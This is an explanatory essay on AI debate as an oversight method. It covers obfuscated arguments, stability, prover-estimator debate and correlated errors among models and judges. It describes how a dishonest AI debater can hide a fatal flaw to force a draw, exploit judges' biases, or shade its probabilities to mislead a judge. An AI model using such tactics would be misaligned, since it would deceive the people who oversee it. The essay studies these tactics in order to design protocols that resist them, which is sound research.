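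A challenger trained to win may also have the wrong incentive. If the judge rewards it for exposing any false subclaim, it wins 20% of the time by attacking a study and only 5% of the time by attacking P. Training would therefore favor attacks on studies, even though most of those wins would not overturn the conclusion. The incentive improves when the challenger has good reason to think the conclusion is false. In that case, P is false with probability 48% and each study with probability 42%, so the challenger is slightly more likely to win by attacking P.

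### Flaws that neither debater can locate

Each of these rules requires the subclaims to differ in a way the challenger can see, and an obfuscated argument removes those differences. In the earlier example from formal logic, with one false leaf among four, a challenger that knows the conclusion is false gives each leaf a 75% chance of being true. It disagrees with the proponent equally about all four, and any one of them being false would damage the argument equally, so all four rules end in a tie.

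Barnes and Christiano also illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit product of two secret primes. A fast primality test doesn't reveal these primes, as in the earlier factoring example. In a slightly tidied version of their example, a dishonest proponent claims that the number is prime and offers two subclaims, that it has no prime factor up to some value X and that it has none between X and its square root. The smaller of the two primes must lie in one of these ranges, so exactly one subclaim is false. The proponent chooses X so that neither debater has reason to favor one range over the other.

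The challenger can only reply that one of the two subclaims must be wrong. If it could reliably tell which, it could factor the number by repeating the choice at each further split. Its own case is a proof that the primality test works, consisting of a lemma and an argument that the lemma implies the test is correct. But the proponent can likewise reply that one of these steps must be wrong, though it doesn't know which.

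According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the opponent of an obfuscated argument can do no better than guess at random. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* says the dishonest debater can use such arguments to force a draw, because in the older protocols a debater loses unless it identifies a flaw in its opponent's argument.

Barnes and Christiano didn't expect the prime-number example itself to defeat debate, because the honest debater could probably persuade the judge that checking a proof is much easier than factoring. If the proof had a mistake, the opponent should have found it, whereas failing to find a factor is very weak evidence that none exists. They were more worried by what happened with physics puzzles, where they could see no such difference between the arguments.

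### The physics debates of 2020

Barnes and Christiano had people play the debaters as well as the judge. The debaters knew a good deal of physics, and one defended the right answer to a puzzle while the other defended a wrong one. To qualify as judges, online workers took a short test on which they had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the debates would be about something they couldn't work out for themselves. In each round the debaters stated their claims and objections, and one disputed claim went forward to the next round. A person can't be copied partway through a debate for later cross-examination, so a teammate who had seen only the earlier part could answer the questions instead.

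The team had been changing the rules to block one dishonest tactic after another, then found one they couldn't block. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. As far as the team could tell, this was possible for every physics question they were studying, including ones about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. At the early splits it was unclear which half of the argument contained the error, and there seemed to be no easier way to find it than examining every node.

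The debater can use this method without knowing where the error will end up. It starts from the answer it must defend and looks for a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim must be substantial enough that, if it is false, assuming it would help to prove the answer. It must also be something an honest debater might plausibly assert. The debater then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, and defends both statements in the same way. After enough repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected so many substantial false assumptions that almost anything follows from them.

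The honest arguments weren't short either. Barnes and Christiano published two partial trees for right answers, each with around 30 nodes even though less than half of the tree had been expanded. These are the trees mentioned earlier, in which the debaters' largest disagreement about a leaf was only about four percentage points. In another honest tree, for a puzzle about three icebergs, only one branch had reached a leaf after more than 20 nodes. Barnes and Christiano thought the honest debater would probably lose if the judge had to decide one particular node, because nobody had prepared good enough supporting quotations for it. So an honest debater can lose while defending a true claim because of how it happened to lay out the argument.

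This is evidence that skilled people can construct such arguments, but it doesn't show how often the arguments would win. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Barnes said that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for the work, in which people pretended to be the models and tried to exploit the rules. The team also hadn't systematically shown the dishonest arguments to other physicists to see whether they could find the errors. The benefit of the tactic was less clear in debates without a fixed structure, because a dishonest debater had easier tricks available. But AI systems may be better than people at constructing these arguments. Obfuscation also emerged without anyone designing it, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues take as a sign that training could drift towards it.

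### Why an honest argument looks the same to the judge

A judge may face an argument with 1,000 leaves, all of which must be true for the argument to hold. One debater says the argument is sound, and the other says it contains a mistake but can't say where. Every leaf the judge opens will be true if the argument is honest, and almost every leaf will be true if it is obfuscated.

Suppose the judge starts out thinking it equally likely that the argument is sound or has exactly one false leaf. Opening a random leaf and finding it true raises the probability that the argument is sound from 50% to 50.025%. After 500 true leaves the probability is only 67%, and reaching 95% takes about 950, which is nearly all of them. If the only alternative to a sound argument were one with 100 false leaves, about 30 true leaves would raise the probability to 96%.

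The statement "there is a flaw, but I can't locate it" doesn't help the judge much, because a dishonest challenger can say the same about a sound argument. It would count for little if the judge knew that a competent challenger could have found any flaw. Barnes and Christiano list three reasons the proponent of a sound argument may be unable to show that a competent challenger could have done so. It may not be true, the proponent may not know whether it is true, or the proponent may know it only from experience that it can't put into an argument.

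An honest expert's argument, like an obfuscated one, is often not the reason anyone came to believe the conclusion, so this artificiality doesn't reliably identify obfuscation. A physicist may reach the answer by a shortcut that feels right after years of practice, but a judge without that experience can't check it. The honest debater must then construct a longer argument from simpler steps, which may be just as different from how it actually reasoned and just as hard for it to search for errors.

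The original debate theorem suggested that a judge with limited time could settle anything in PSPACE. Barnes and Christiano argued, more pessimistically, that if the debaters' time is limited too, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, the class of problems where someone can write out an entire proof and a judge can check it with the help of random choices. In the discussion under their post, a reader proposed that both debaters write out a full argument in advance and then quote from each other's. The reply was that this is close to how they would expect to run debates in practice, but that it works only for arguments short enough to write down. Recursive debate was attractive because it would not require anyone to write out the whole argument.

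### Objecting to the argument as a whole

If the challenger can't identify the flawed subclaim, perhaps the rules shouldn't require it to. It needs to be able to say instead that the argument is of a kind that would probably contain a hidden flaw. The meta-debate question described earlier doesn't help, because it lets a challenger dispute the step from the subclaims to the conclusion, and in an obfuscated argument that step is valid.

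Another reader of the post suggested a debate on that question. The reply called this the obvious next step, but doubted that the honest debater could support the objection. The debater's reason might be that it has solved many physics problems and feels this approach will get messy. Barnes made a related point to Filan about a model that relies on a rule of thumb because it worked throughout its training data. To check that claim in a debate, someone would have to go back through the data. The honest debater may therefore be right to distrust the argument but unable to give the judge any evidence against it.

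The protocol of Li and colleagues lets the challenger object to the whole argument in a way that doesn't depend on experience. Suppose the proponent says that 50 of 99 published papers support its claim, and the majority decides. One wrong answer among the 50 would reverse the result. The challenger can show this by counting, without knowing anything about the papers, and then wins immediately. If the argument is robust enough to survive this objection, the challenger picks a subclaim at random, using calculated weights.

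A challenger can raise this objection without finding the flaw, but it shows only that the argument is fragile, so it also defeats a proponent who has a true claim and a fragile argument. An argument that splits into two parts at a time can look fairly robust at each split and still fail if any one of its thousand leaves is false, so the limit on fragility has to be strict.

### Cross-examination and distrust of long arguments

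Cross-examination works against a proponent that switches meanings, but it helps much less against one that can answer openly about the details. A copy of the proponent can consistently answer that it doesn't believe RSA-2048 has a factor below X, and if asked how it knows, it can say that each step is very likely. Barnes and Christiano had included cross-examination in their rules by 2020, and they said plainly that those rules didn't solve the problem.

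The remaining option is for the judge to distrust any long argument in which every step must be right, and there is a good statistical case for this. The two honest physics trees would have had more than 60 nodes when complete. If a conclusion depended on 60 independent subclaims, each with a 99% probability of being true, its probability would be only about 55%. So a judge who can't be more than 99% sure of each step shouldn't be confident in the conclusion, even if the debater is honest.

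But the same policy discards true conclusions whose only available arguments are long. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this. In their protocol, the challenger spreads its doubt over all the subclaims instead of naming one, so a proponent with a fragile argument loses on average, whether its claim is true or false. They consider this the safe way to fail, and point out that the proponent needs to find only one robust argument among all the possible arguments for its claim. They also argue that anyone should be suspicious of an argument that depends very precisely on many imprecise judgments.

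How much this matters depends on how many important truths have a robust argument. Barnes and Christiano thought many important decisions couldn't be justified by arguments small enough or robust enough for a judge to verify. They also thought experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Neither side has measured the proportion, and it probably varies a lot between fields.

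### Whether the challenger needs to attack a part at all

Abram Demski's *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* questions the assumption behind all the targeting rules, *factored cognition*, which is the idea that people can answer a hard question by dividing it into parts small enough to check. Demski wanted an argument for debate that didn't rely on it. In his version, the challenger offers a *defeater*, any explanation of why the proposal is bad. For example, a person asks what to do with $100, and one AI suggests buying a kitten. The other objects that the person may soon have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten. Neither AI has listed any premises, and the objection doesn't deny one.

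This version must instead assume that every bad proposal and every bad objection has an explanation of why it is bad that a person could understand. The judge assesses each contribution as it comes. A debater who makes an apparently decisive objection gains one point, and the opponent loses two.

The unequal scores are meant to encourage a losing debater to give up. Suppose the debater can always find a dishonest reply that convinces the judge for the moment, but the opponent will refute it if the debate continues. If the debate ends after each turn with probability e, a dishonest reply gains 1 point and then loses 2 with probability 1 − e, for an average of 2e − 1. This is negative when the debate is more likely to continue than to end. If the loss were only 1 point, the average would be e, so the debater would always gain on average by continuing to argue in the hope of having the last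 word.

In the discussion that followed, Rohin Shah pointed out that the same penalty could silence an honest challenger, who does better to concede if a truthful objection has more than a 50% chance of meeting a dishonest but convincing reply. He also objected more generally that if every argument, honest or not, has some convincing defeater, then no scoring rule based on the judge's verdicts can make honesty the only stable strategy. Demski agreed that his case for unequal scores required strange assumptions, under which debate looked doomed anyway. He still hoped that honest defeaters would be easier to find in training than dishonest ones. Shah withdrew his claim that Demski's assumptions reintroduce factored cognition.

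Demski's challenger would do well in the prime-number debate. It could answer that the number fails a primality test and defend the test with a proof short enough for the judge to check in full, so it wouldn't have to choose between the two ranges. A physicist who rejects a wrong answer based only on long practice with similar puzzles would gain much less from the same rules. The physicist could reject the argument as a whole, but the judge couldn't tell that objection from a bluff.

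## Arguments whose conclusion survives small errors

Recursive debate works better when small errors in the subclaims barely change the conclusion. A review of forty studies can still be right if a few of them are wrong, for example, whereas one false line invalidates a proof. When an argument tolerates small errors, a badly wrong conclusion must rest on a badly wrong subclaim, which is easier to dispute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this insensitivity to small errors *stability*. An honest proponent needs a stable argument to win under their prover-estimator protocol, in which the challenger assigns probabilities to the proponent's subclaims.

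### Errors that shrink at every level

The definition of 2025 compares two sets of probabilities for the same subclaims. Let aᵢ be the correct probability of subclaim yᵢ given the answers to the subclaims before it, and bᵢ the stated one. With M as the aggregation rule, a decomposition is *(ε, ρ)-stable* if, whenever

|bᵢ − aᵢ| < ε for every i and every set of earlier answers,

it follows that

|P_b(M gives yes) − P_a(M gives yes)| < ρε.

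If every subclaim's probability is off by less than ε, the conclusion's probability is off by less than ρε. Since ρ is below 1, the bound on the conclusion's error is smaller than the bound on each subclaim's error.

A debate uses the contrapositive of the definition, which is that if the conclusion is off by ρε or more, some subclaim is off by at least ε. With ρ = 1/2 and ε = 0.1, a conclusion that is off by 5 percentage points has a subclaim that is off by at least 10. That subclaim has a part that is off by at least 10, and so on down to a leaf. For a product of probabilities, the guaranteed error was divided by q at every split. Under stability, some subclaim at every level is off by at least ε, so the judge only needs to detect an error of that size, however deep the tree is.

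Suppose three subclaims are all true and a debater gives each a probability of 95%. If all three must hold, the debater's figure for the conclusion is 0.95³, or 85.7%, which is off by 14.3 points. If most of them must hold, the conclusion fails only when at least two subclaims do. For an error of ε in each, that has a probability of

3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ = 3ε² − 2ε³,

or 0.7% at ε = 0.05. At ε = 0.1 the majority's error is 0.028, well within the limit of 0.05 for ρ = 1/2. At ε = 0.2 it is 0.104 and just misses the limit of 0.1. The rule passes for any ε up to about 0.19. The rule that all three must hold never passes, because its error is larger than ε for every ε between 0 and 1.

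Stability at one value of ε only keeps the errors above the leaves below ρε. They go on shrinking if the rule is also stable for smaller errors, as the majority is. Starting from an error of 10% in each leaf, the two rules move in opposite directions:

| Levels above the leaves | All three must hold | Most of three must hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.1% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 61.3% | 0.23% |
| 3 | 94.2% | 0.0016% |

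### Majorities of evidence

Few arguments come as majority votes, but Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, reported a way to convert the others. They had proved that an argument has a stable version whenever the claims that people judge at the bottom of the argument have enough independent pieces of evidence. The conversion replaces each judgment with a majority vote among separately supported versions of it. They credit the approach to John von Neumann, who worked in the 1950s on building reliable machines from unreliable components. He carried each signal on many lines and restored it by majority vote before errors could accumulate.

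Suppose a claim needs all ten of its parts to be true. If each part has a 5% chance of error, the conclusion is off by 40 points. Now suppose the majority of five independent pieces of evidence decides each part, and each piece has a 5% chance of being wrong. That majority is wrong only 0.12% of the time, so the conclusion is off by about 1.2 points, within the limit of 2.5 for ρ = 1/2. With three pieces per part, the conclusion would still be off by 7 points, which is over the limit.

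Repetition makes the argument much larger. The ten subclaims become 50, and the increase multiplies from level to level. With three levels, the tree grows from 1,000 leaves to 125,000, and each original leaf needs 5³ = 125 independent pieces of evidence. In general, with κ votes per judgment and depth d, each original leaf needs κ^d pieces. A much-studied drug might have 125 trials behind it, but very few independent sources can show which version of a library a production system runs.

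The proof also requires better evidence than this example does. The probability that any given vote is wrong must be below ε/(4n), regardless of how the other votes turn out, where n is the length of the question in bits. For ε = 0.05 and a 1,000-bit question, that limit is one in 80,000.

### The correction of 2026

Brown-Cohen and colleagues reported in a July 2026 revision that an earlier version of their main theorem contained a mistake. It came from the definition of stability, and three new co-authors found and fixed it. The 2025 definition limits the error in each subclaim's probability given the earlier answers, while the corrected definition limits the error in its *marginal* probability, which is not conditioned on those answers.

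One of the two conditions can hold without the other, as in Adams and Levine's example of three premises, each with an uncertainty of 10%, and the conclusion that at least two of them are true. Suppose the premises are subclaims A, B and C, all of them true, and a challenger describes the worst case, in which each pair is false together 5% of the time and the conclusion fails 15% of the time. The challenger's probability for each subclaim is off by only 10 points. But the description also implies that if A is false, B has a 50% chance of being false, which is off by 50 points. The 2025 definition's guarantee doesn't apply when a conditional probability is that far off. The proponent can hardly show that the 50% is wrong either, because it concerns what would follow if A were false, and A is true.

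Under the new condition, if every marginal probability is off by at most ε, the conclusion may be off by at most a fixed multiple of ε. The smallest multiple that works is the sensitivity number F, which Li and colleagues use in their protocol to choose subclaims. For three true subclaims, F is 3 if the conclusion requires all of them and 1.5 if it requires at least two.

The revision's larger example is a drug that two thirds of published studies support. To reverse the majority, an opponent must overturn a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the supporting ones. If the opponent picks that quarter at random, each supporting study has only a 25% chance of being overturned, yet the verdict flips every time, so F is 4.

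Errors can't shrink under this condition. If some set of wrong answers reverses the conclusion, a challenger can say that they are all wrong together with probability ε, which makes the conclusion wrong with probability ε too. So F is at least 1 for any rule that wrong answers can reverse, and a good argument can only slow the growth of error. After d splits, the guaranteed error in a leaf is δ/F^d, where δ is the error in the conclusion. If the drug claim had rested on 60 studies, and each study on 60 further items in the same way for three levels, the leaf error would be at least δ/64, while the bound for products would guarantee only δ/216,000.

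Adams's degrees of essentialness give an upper limit on F when all the premises are true. In the hospital example the degrees add up to 2, so if each premise has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 2% chance of being wrong.

Under the correction, the majority construction can also increase the worst-case error. Ten parts that must all hold have an F of 10, so marginal errors of 5% can make the conclusion wrong up to 50% of the time. With five votes for each part, the errors add up to 25% per part. Three wrong votes defeat a part, so a challenger who can choose which errors occur together can defeat each part up to 8.3% of the time, and at least one part up to 83% of the time. Extra votes help when errors are independent, but they give such a challenger more errors to combine. The revision no longer offers the construction as a way to achieve stability.

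### What correlated votes are worth

Suppose n votes each have the same chance of being wrong, and write σ² for the variance of a single error (counted as 1 if the vote is wrong and 0 if it is right). Let r be the correlation between any two errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always occur together. The variance of the share of wrong votes adds up n single variances and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ² each, divided by n²:

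σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n.

For m independent votes the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes,

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

If every pair of votes has correlation r, the effective number of independent votes never exceeds 1/r. With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred votes count as about nine independent ones, and a million count as fewer than ten.

The effective number measures how steady the average is, but how often the majority errs depends on how the failures cluster. Suppose the five pieces of evidence for a part all draw on one data set, which has a 1% chance of being corrupt. If it is corrupt, all five are wrong; otherwise, each is wrong independently 4% of the time. Any single piece is still wrong about 5% of the time, as before, but the majority is now wrong 1.06% of the time instead of 0.12%. Adding more pieces from the same data set cannot bring that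 below 1%. If all ten parts of the earlier argument have this problem, each with its own data set, the conclusion fails about 10% of the time, four times the limit.

A judge who checks the pieces of evidence one by one finds the same 5% error rate whether or not the pieces share a data set. To detect the dependence, the judge has to look for joint failures or know where the evidence came from. When Brown-Cohen and Irving announced the construction, they left open whether a person who sees three pieces of evidence for a claim can tell if the pieces are independent, and whether stable arguments exist under some weaker assumption.

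### Programs and models that fail together

Software engineers faced the same question when they tried to make programs reliable by voting. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a voter takes the majority output. The method relies on the assumption that programs written independently fail independently. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption with 27 versions written from one specification.

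*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that the program versions were extremely reliable individually, but that more than one failed on the same input substantially more often than expected. Each version went through a million tests. The programmers had worked at two universities, so copying between colleagues cannot fully explain the overlap. Ganssle, who writes about embedded software, quotes the experimenters' conclusion that a model based on independence "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level" for the problem they used.

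Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had misdescribed it. We shouldn't read too much into the 99%, both because of this dispute and because the result concerns only one programming problem. Voting can still be useful, since joint failures can be more common than independence predicts and still be rarer than single failures. But designers can't trust an overall error rate they get by simply multiplying small ones together. Butler and Finelli go further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that at very high levels of reliability no experiment could justify assuming independence. A deep debate tree would face the same difficulty, since its leaves may each need an error rate of one in ten million.

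Language models tend to make the same errors, so several models that agree provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the formula above, three such models are worth 1.2 independent ones, while three people are worth between 1.9 and 2.5. Some of the correlation may not reflect shared misconceptions, because when an event surprises everybody, even excellent forecasters err in the same direction.

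*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used questions with known answers to measure how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company had publicly stated any direct relationship between them. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, so better models may not provide more independent evidence.

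*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors weaken a majority vote. Models that got an item wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the items, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right only 75% of the time but erred independently, their majority would be right about 98% of the time. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the items, but a majority vote can't identify which model is right.

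Prover-estimator debate can't avoid the problem of dependent evidence by using very different models. In the comments on the 2025 announcement, a reader asked what happens if the proponent knows where a flaw is and the challenger doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes the two have the same heuristics, which in practice means using the same model or similar ones. With a very different or stronger proponent, he expected some arguments that the challenger couldn't defend against. The debaters therefore need to be similar, which makes evidence that they both generate or vet less likely to be independent.

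### Judges who err in one direction

Judges' mistakes are also correlated if the judges share a prejudice. In the same discussion, Charlie Steiner imagined judges who always rate gloomy claims as improbable and cheerful ones as probable. Because the proponent writes the subclaims, it can learn to word them to exploit this bias. The challenger might predict the biased ratings and report those, but they may be inconsistent with each other, and the proponent could then win by pointing this out.

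Irving described debate as a way to speed up a much larger computation, in which people would judge every branch of the tree. If biased judges make the full computation unsafe, debate is unsafe too, and he didn't claim that the protocol solves this problem. He thought a better protocol might help by tolerating some kinds of systematic error. He called the problem a big issue and gave automated safety research as one example, because people love to be optimistic that a new safety scheme will work.

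One proposed rule assumes that people are wrong about at most a fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. The challenger may pick any set of questions up to that fraction and replace the judge's answers to them with its own. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the proponent wins exactly when it has an argument that survives errors in a fraction ε of the answers. To stop the challenger from changing the set during the debate, a copy of the challenger saved at the start decides whether each question belongs to it. Cross-examination applies the same method to the proponent.

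The weak point is the set of questions over which ε, the allowed share of wrong answers, is measured. People may be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally face, but trained debaters could steer the debate towards strange questions on which people are nearly always wrong. An ε of 1% can also be far too large. If questions about migraine make up less than 1% of the total, a challenger could replace every answer about migraine, and no argument for a migraine drug would survive. Developers can observe the questions that trained debaters put to the judge, and measuring ε over those would avoid the mismatch between normal questions and debated ones. But developers would still have to assume that people answer most of the debated questions correctly, often with no known answers to check against. Bigger teams with more expertise and time could partly check that assumption.

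### No answer in place of a wrong one

A safety case has to cover what happens when these assumptions fail. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* describes a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside an AI company, and sets out what a developer would have to show before trusting it. The argument relies on a hypothetical computation M, which would expand every possible argument and counterargument and have simulated human judges decide every branch. Running M would take far too much computation. The developer would instead have to show that debate gives nearly the same outputs as M, and that M would mostly be right.

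Stability matters because training only gets close to the ideal strategies, so debate reproduces M with slightly shifted probabilities. The developer must therefore show that small shifts don't change M's answers. The sketch leaves a placeholder for that evidence. According to the sketch, a developer might be able to transform an unstable M into a stable version, M*, and then show that the two give approximately the same outputs. Some future protocols might not need M to be stable.

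According to the sketch, random judge errors should average out over training, so the concern is systematic errors. A developer would have to limit how far people's judgments differ from the truth and how far the simulated judge's differ from people's. Trial debates in mathematics could test people's judgments against known answers, though good performance there may not carry over to questions without known answers. The sketch also says it is hard to determine how low the systematic error must be.

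A failure of stability is less dangerous than a failure of human judgment, such as a shared prejudice, which can produce a confident wrong answer. According to the sketch, instability doesn't produce false outputs because prover-estimator debate returns no answer to an unstable question. The 2026 theorem supports this only on average. It shows that an honest challenger can limit what a dishonest proponent earns over many questions, even when the arguments are unstable, but it doesn't guarantee the right outcome in each debate. A protocol that doesn't answer most of the questions a company cares about would also be safe but not very useful, a limitation acknowledged in the sketch.

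### Barnes's objection

Beth Barnes, who had run the physics debates in which obfuscated arguments appeared, replied to Brown-Cohen and Irving's announcement. She was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split questions into parts. She also found the title *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* a bit misleading. The 2026 revision keeps the title, although its abstract says only that the protocol mitigates the problem.

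Barnes's objection depends on the difference between two guarantees. *Soundness* means that a dishonest proponent can't benefit from a false claim, and *completeness* means that an honest proponent of a true claim can win. She had always regarded obfuscation as a problem for completeness, since a judge can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. Her original question was how to tell a certain class of honest arguments from dishonest ones that look the same, and she said that the new protocol doesn't solve the examples she had given.

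In the debate over whether a large number is prime, one argument divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor, and another relies on the proof of a primality test. Both are fragile, because the first needs the claim to hold for every range and the second needs every lemma. But the debaters could quickly find a flaw only in the proof. Barnes would like a protocol that accepts long, fragile arguments if the debaters would be able to find any flaw in them. Stability depends only on how errors affect the conclusion, so it does not distinguish the proof from the list of ranges.

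Barnes also allowed that the problem might rarely arise in practice. Her method for building obfuscated arguments might not work for every claim. It is also possible that most things debaters know have a short and stable enough argument, and that the honest players in her experiments could have done better with more independent lines of evidence. She thought counterexamples to this second possibility were easy to find, such as a model that has learned to translate a language without paired texts, but they may be uncommon.

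Irving agreed and hoped to see more experiments with human participants and more data sets that test for obfuscation, since he thought the studies done since 2020 had been too small or too weak to detect it. Barnes wanted such experiments to use well-informed, trained judges and to test whether debate reaches the right answer with very high reliability. Showing a small but statistically significant gain over a baseline requires many examples, which leaves few resources for each one and makes them shallow.

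Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the safety case sketch, argued that the result should significantly change the views of readers who hadn't already seen obfuscation as purely a completeness problem. He had a point, because a dishonest debater could force a draw with an obfuscated argument in the older protocols, and a proof that this no longer benefits the debater is real progress. The proof doesn't establish how many honest arguments the protocol discards.

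When another reader asked for a claim that might have no stable argument, Barnes answered that the 2025 definition excludes any argument in which errors accumulate, including every proof that needs all its steps. She added that stability trades off against compactness, and that what matters is how fast the judge gains evidence about who is dishonest. The 2026 definition no longer excludes proofs outright, but a step with q true parts that must all hold has an F of q, so the guaranteed error in a leaf is again δ/q^d. Her objection therefore still applies as a practical difficulty.

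Irving also required that the proponent know the correct answers to its subclaims. Without this requirement, one could make almost any argument stable with an algebraic trick that spreads each fact over a very large number of related quantities, so that any falsehood would change many of them. The proponent would then be defending quantities it could not compute.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that the questions people care about fall into two groups, those that depend precisely on each step, such as mathematical proofs, and those that rest on a lot of noisy evidence, such as scientific findings. Debaters could then write the mathematical parts in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and debate only the rest. But many practical arguments mix the two. For example, an argument may need all ten of its engineering judgments to be right, even though a computer couldn't prove any of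 them.

Pfau suggested a way to test how often stable arguments are available. The debaters see a proof from a textbook and argue over whether it uses a certain theorem, while the judge doesn't see the proof. A dishonest debater can offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one has to argue about which proof is more natural, as a researcher would when giving advice. Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence would look like in such a case.

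## Prover-estimator debate: the challenger gives probabilities

A code reviewer can often tell that a change is likely to contain bugs without knowing where they are. Brown-Cohen and Irving give the example of a change that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function, which is probably full of bugs, though even its author may not know which lines are wrong. In older forms of recursive debate, a challenger in this position has to pick a part to attack and usually loses.

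Prover-estimator debate reverses the roles. The challenger only estimates how likely each part is to be right, and the proponent has to find a mistake in those estimates. If neither debater can locate the flaw, the proponent can't show that any estimate is wrong and so gains almost nothing. A proponent whose code works can answer the challenger's doubts with tests. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that no single test needs to convince the challenger, as long as all the tests together make it likely that the code works.

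### The rules, round by round

Before the first round, the proponent answers the question yes or no, and the challenger states the probability that the correct answer is yes. A random draw then gives yes with that probability, and the proponent receives a small reward if the draw matches its answer. Throughout the debate, the challenger loses whatever the proponent gains.

Each round then has five steps:

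1. The proponent says whether the challenger's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
2. The proponent splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. The challenger gives each subclaim a probability, conditional on the answers to the subclaims before it.
4. A random draw gives each subclaim a yes or no with the stated probability, and the aggregation rule turns these into an answer to the claim.
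5. The proponent picks one subclaim to debate next, and the challenger's probability for it carries over to the next round.

Let p be the challenger's earlier probability for the current claim, and let M be 1 if the draw in step 4 leads to a yes and 0 if it leads to a no. Let a be +1 if the proponent said p was too low, −1 if it said too high and 0 if it said about right. The proponent receives

stake × a × (M − p).

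On average, M equals the probability that the new figures imply for the claim. Suppose the challenger gave a 40% probability to the claim that most of five trials are sound, and its new figures for the five trials imply 70%. A proponent who said 40% was too low gains 0.3 times the stake on average, and one who said it was too high loses that much. If the new figures also imply 40%, the average payment is zero whatever the proponent said.

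In the last round, the judge's answer to the remaining question replaces M. A copy of the proponent that hasn't seen the debate supplies the piece of the argument to be judged, for the same reason as in cross-examination.

The judge therefore checks the challenger's probabilities against the truth only once, at a leaf. In every earlier round, the rewards depend only on whether those probabilities are consistent with each other.

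### When nobody knows which part is false

Suppose a claim is true only if all ten of its subclaims are true, exactly one subclaim is false, and neither debater has any idea which. The challenger gives the claim a 0% chance of being true and each subclaim a 10% chance of being false (1/q, where q is the number of subclaims).

The challenger's probabilities for the subclaims must be consistent with its probability for the main claim. If it gives the main claim 0% but gives ten subclaims independent probabilities of 90%, those imply 35% for the main claim, and the proponent could collect 0.35 times the stake by saying that 0% was too low. The challenger avoids this by using Barnes and Christiano's conditional probabilities, which imply 0%.

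The proponent then has to pick a subclaim. If it says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 when the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. On average it receives

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Saying that 90% is too high reverses both signs, so it also averages zero. If the proponent splits the subclaim again and hides any flaw in the same way, each new part has a 1/q², or 1%, chance of being false. The challenger's figures are then even closer to the truth for most parts.

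The challenger needs different probabilities if the proponent knows more about where the bug is likely to be. Suppose that in 40% of code changes, the false subclaim is the one about date handling. A proponent who picks that subclaim and says the challenger's 90% is too high gains 0.4 × 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30 on average. If the challenger lowers its probability for date handling to 60%, the proponent's average gain returns to zero. The challenger still can't find the bug in any particular change, but it now knows as much about the bug's likely location as the proponent can use.

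### Why the stakes have to grow

A dishonest challenger could start with a large error and reduce it gradually, so that no single step looks inconsistent. Suppose the proponent correctly claims that a drug works, because two thirds of the studies support it, and the challenger gives the claim a probability of 60% instead of 100%. For this majority the sensitivity number F is 4, so figures that are off by 10 points for each supporting study can imply a conclusion that is off by 40. If each study rests on further evidence in the same way, the error can shrink to 2.5 points at the next split. The proponent gains nothing from either split, because the figures are consistent, and the judge then exposes an error of just 2.5 points.

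If every stake were 1, the challenger would benefit from lying. By giving the true claim a probability of only 60%, it would reduce the proponent's first reward by an average of 0.4 and lose only 0.025 itself at the end.

Now suppose each stake is four times the one before: 1/64 for the first payment, 1/16 and 1/4 for the two splits, and 1 for the judge's answer. By lying, the challenger saves 0.4/64, or about 0.006, but still loses 0.025. Returning to the truth earlier wouldn't reduce that loss. The challenger would lose 0.4 × 1/16 at the first split or 0.1 × 1/4 at the second, and both equal 0.025.

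The 2025 protocol needed much steeper growth. Its *reward ratio*, the stake in one round divided by the stake in the next, was

r = ε(1 − ρ)/4,

where ε and ρ are the numbers from the definition of stability. With ε = 0.1 and ρ = 1/2, r is 0.0125, so the stakes grow eightyfold each round.

Stability limits the effect of errors only while they stay below ε. A challenger whose figures are off by slightly more than ε might make an honest proponent lose a whole stake in one round. When the challenger's figures return to within ε of the truth, the probability they imply for the current claim is off by less than ρε, or 0.05, while its earlier figure was off by at least 0.1. The proponent is then guaranteed a gain of only 0.05 times the stake, which has to cover all its earlier losses. If stakes grow eightyfold each round, this gain is at least four times the previous stake, while all the earlier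 stakes add up to only about 1.01 times that stake.

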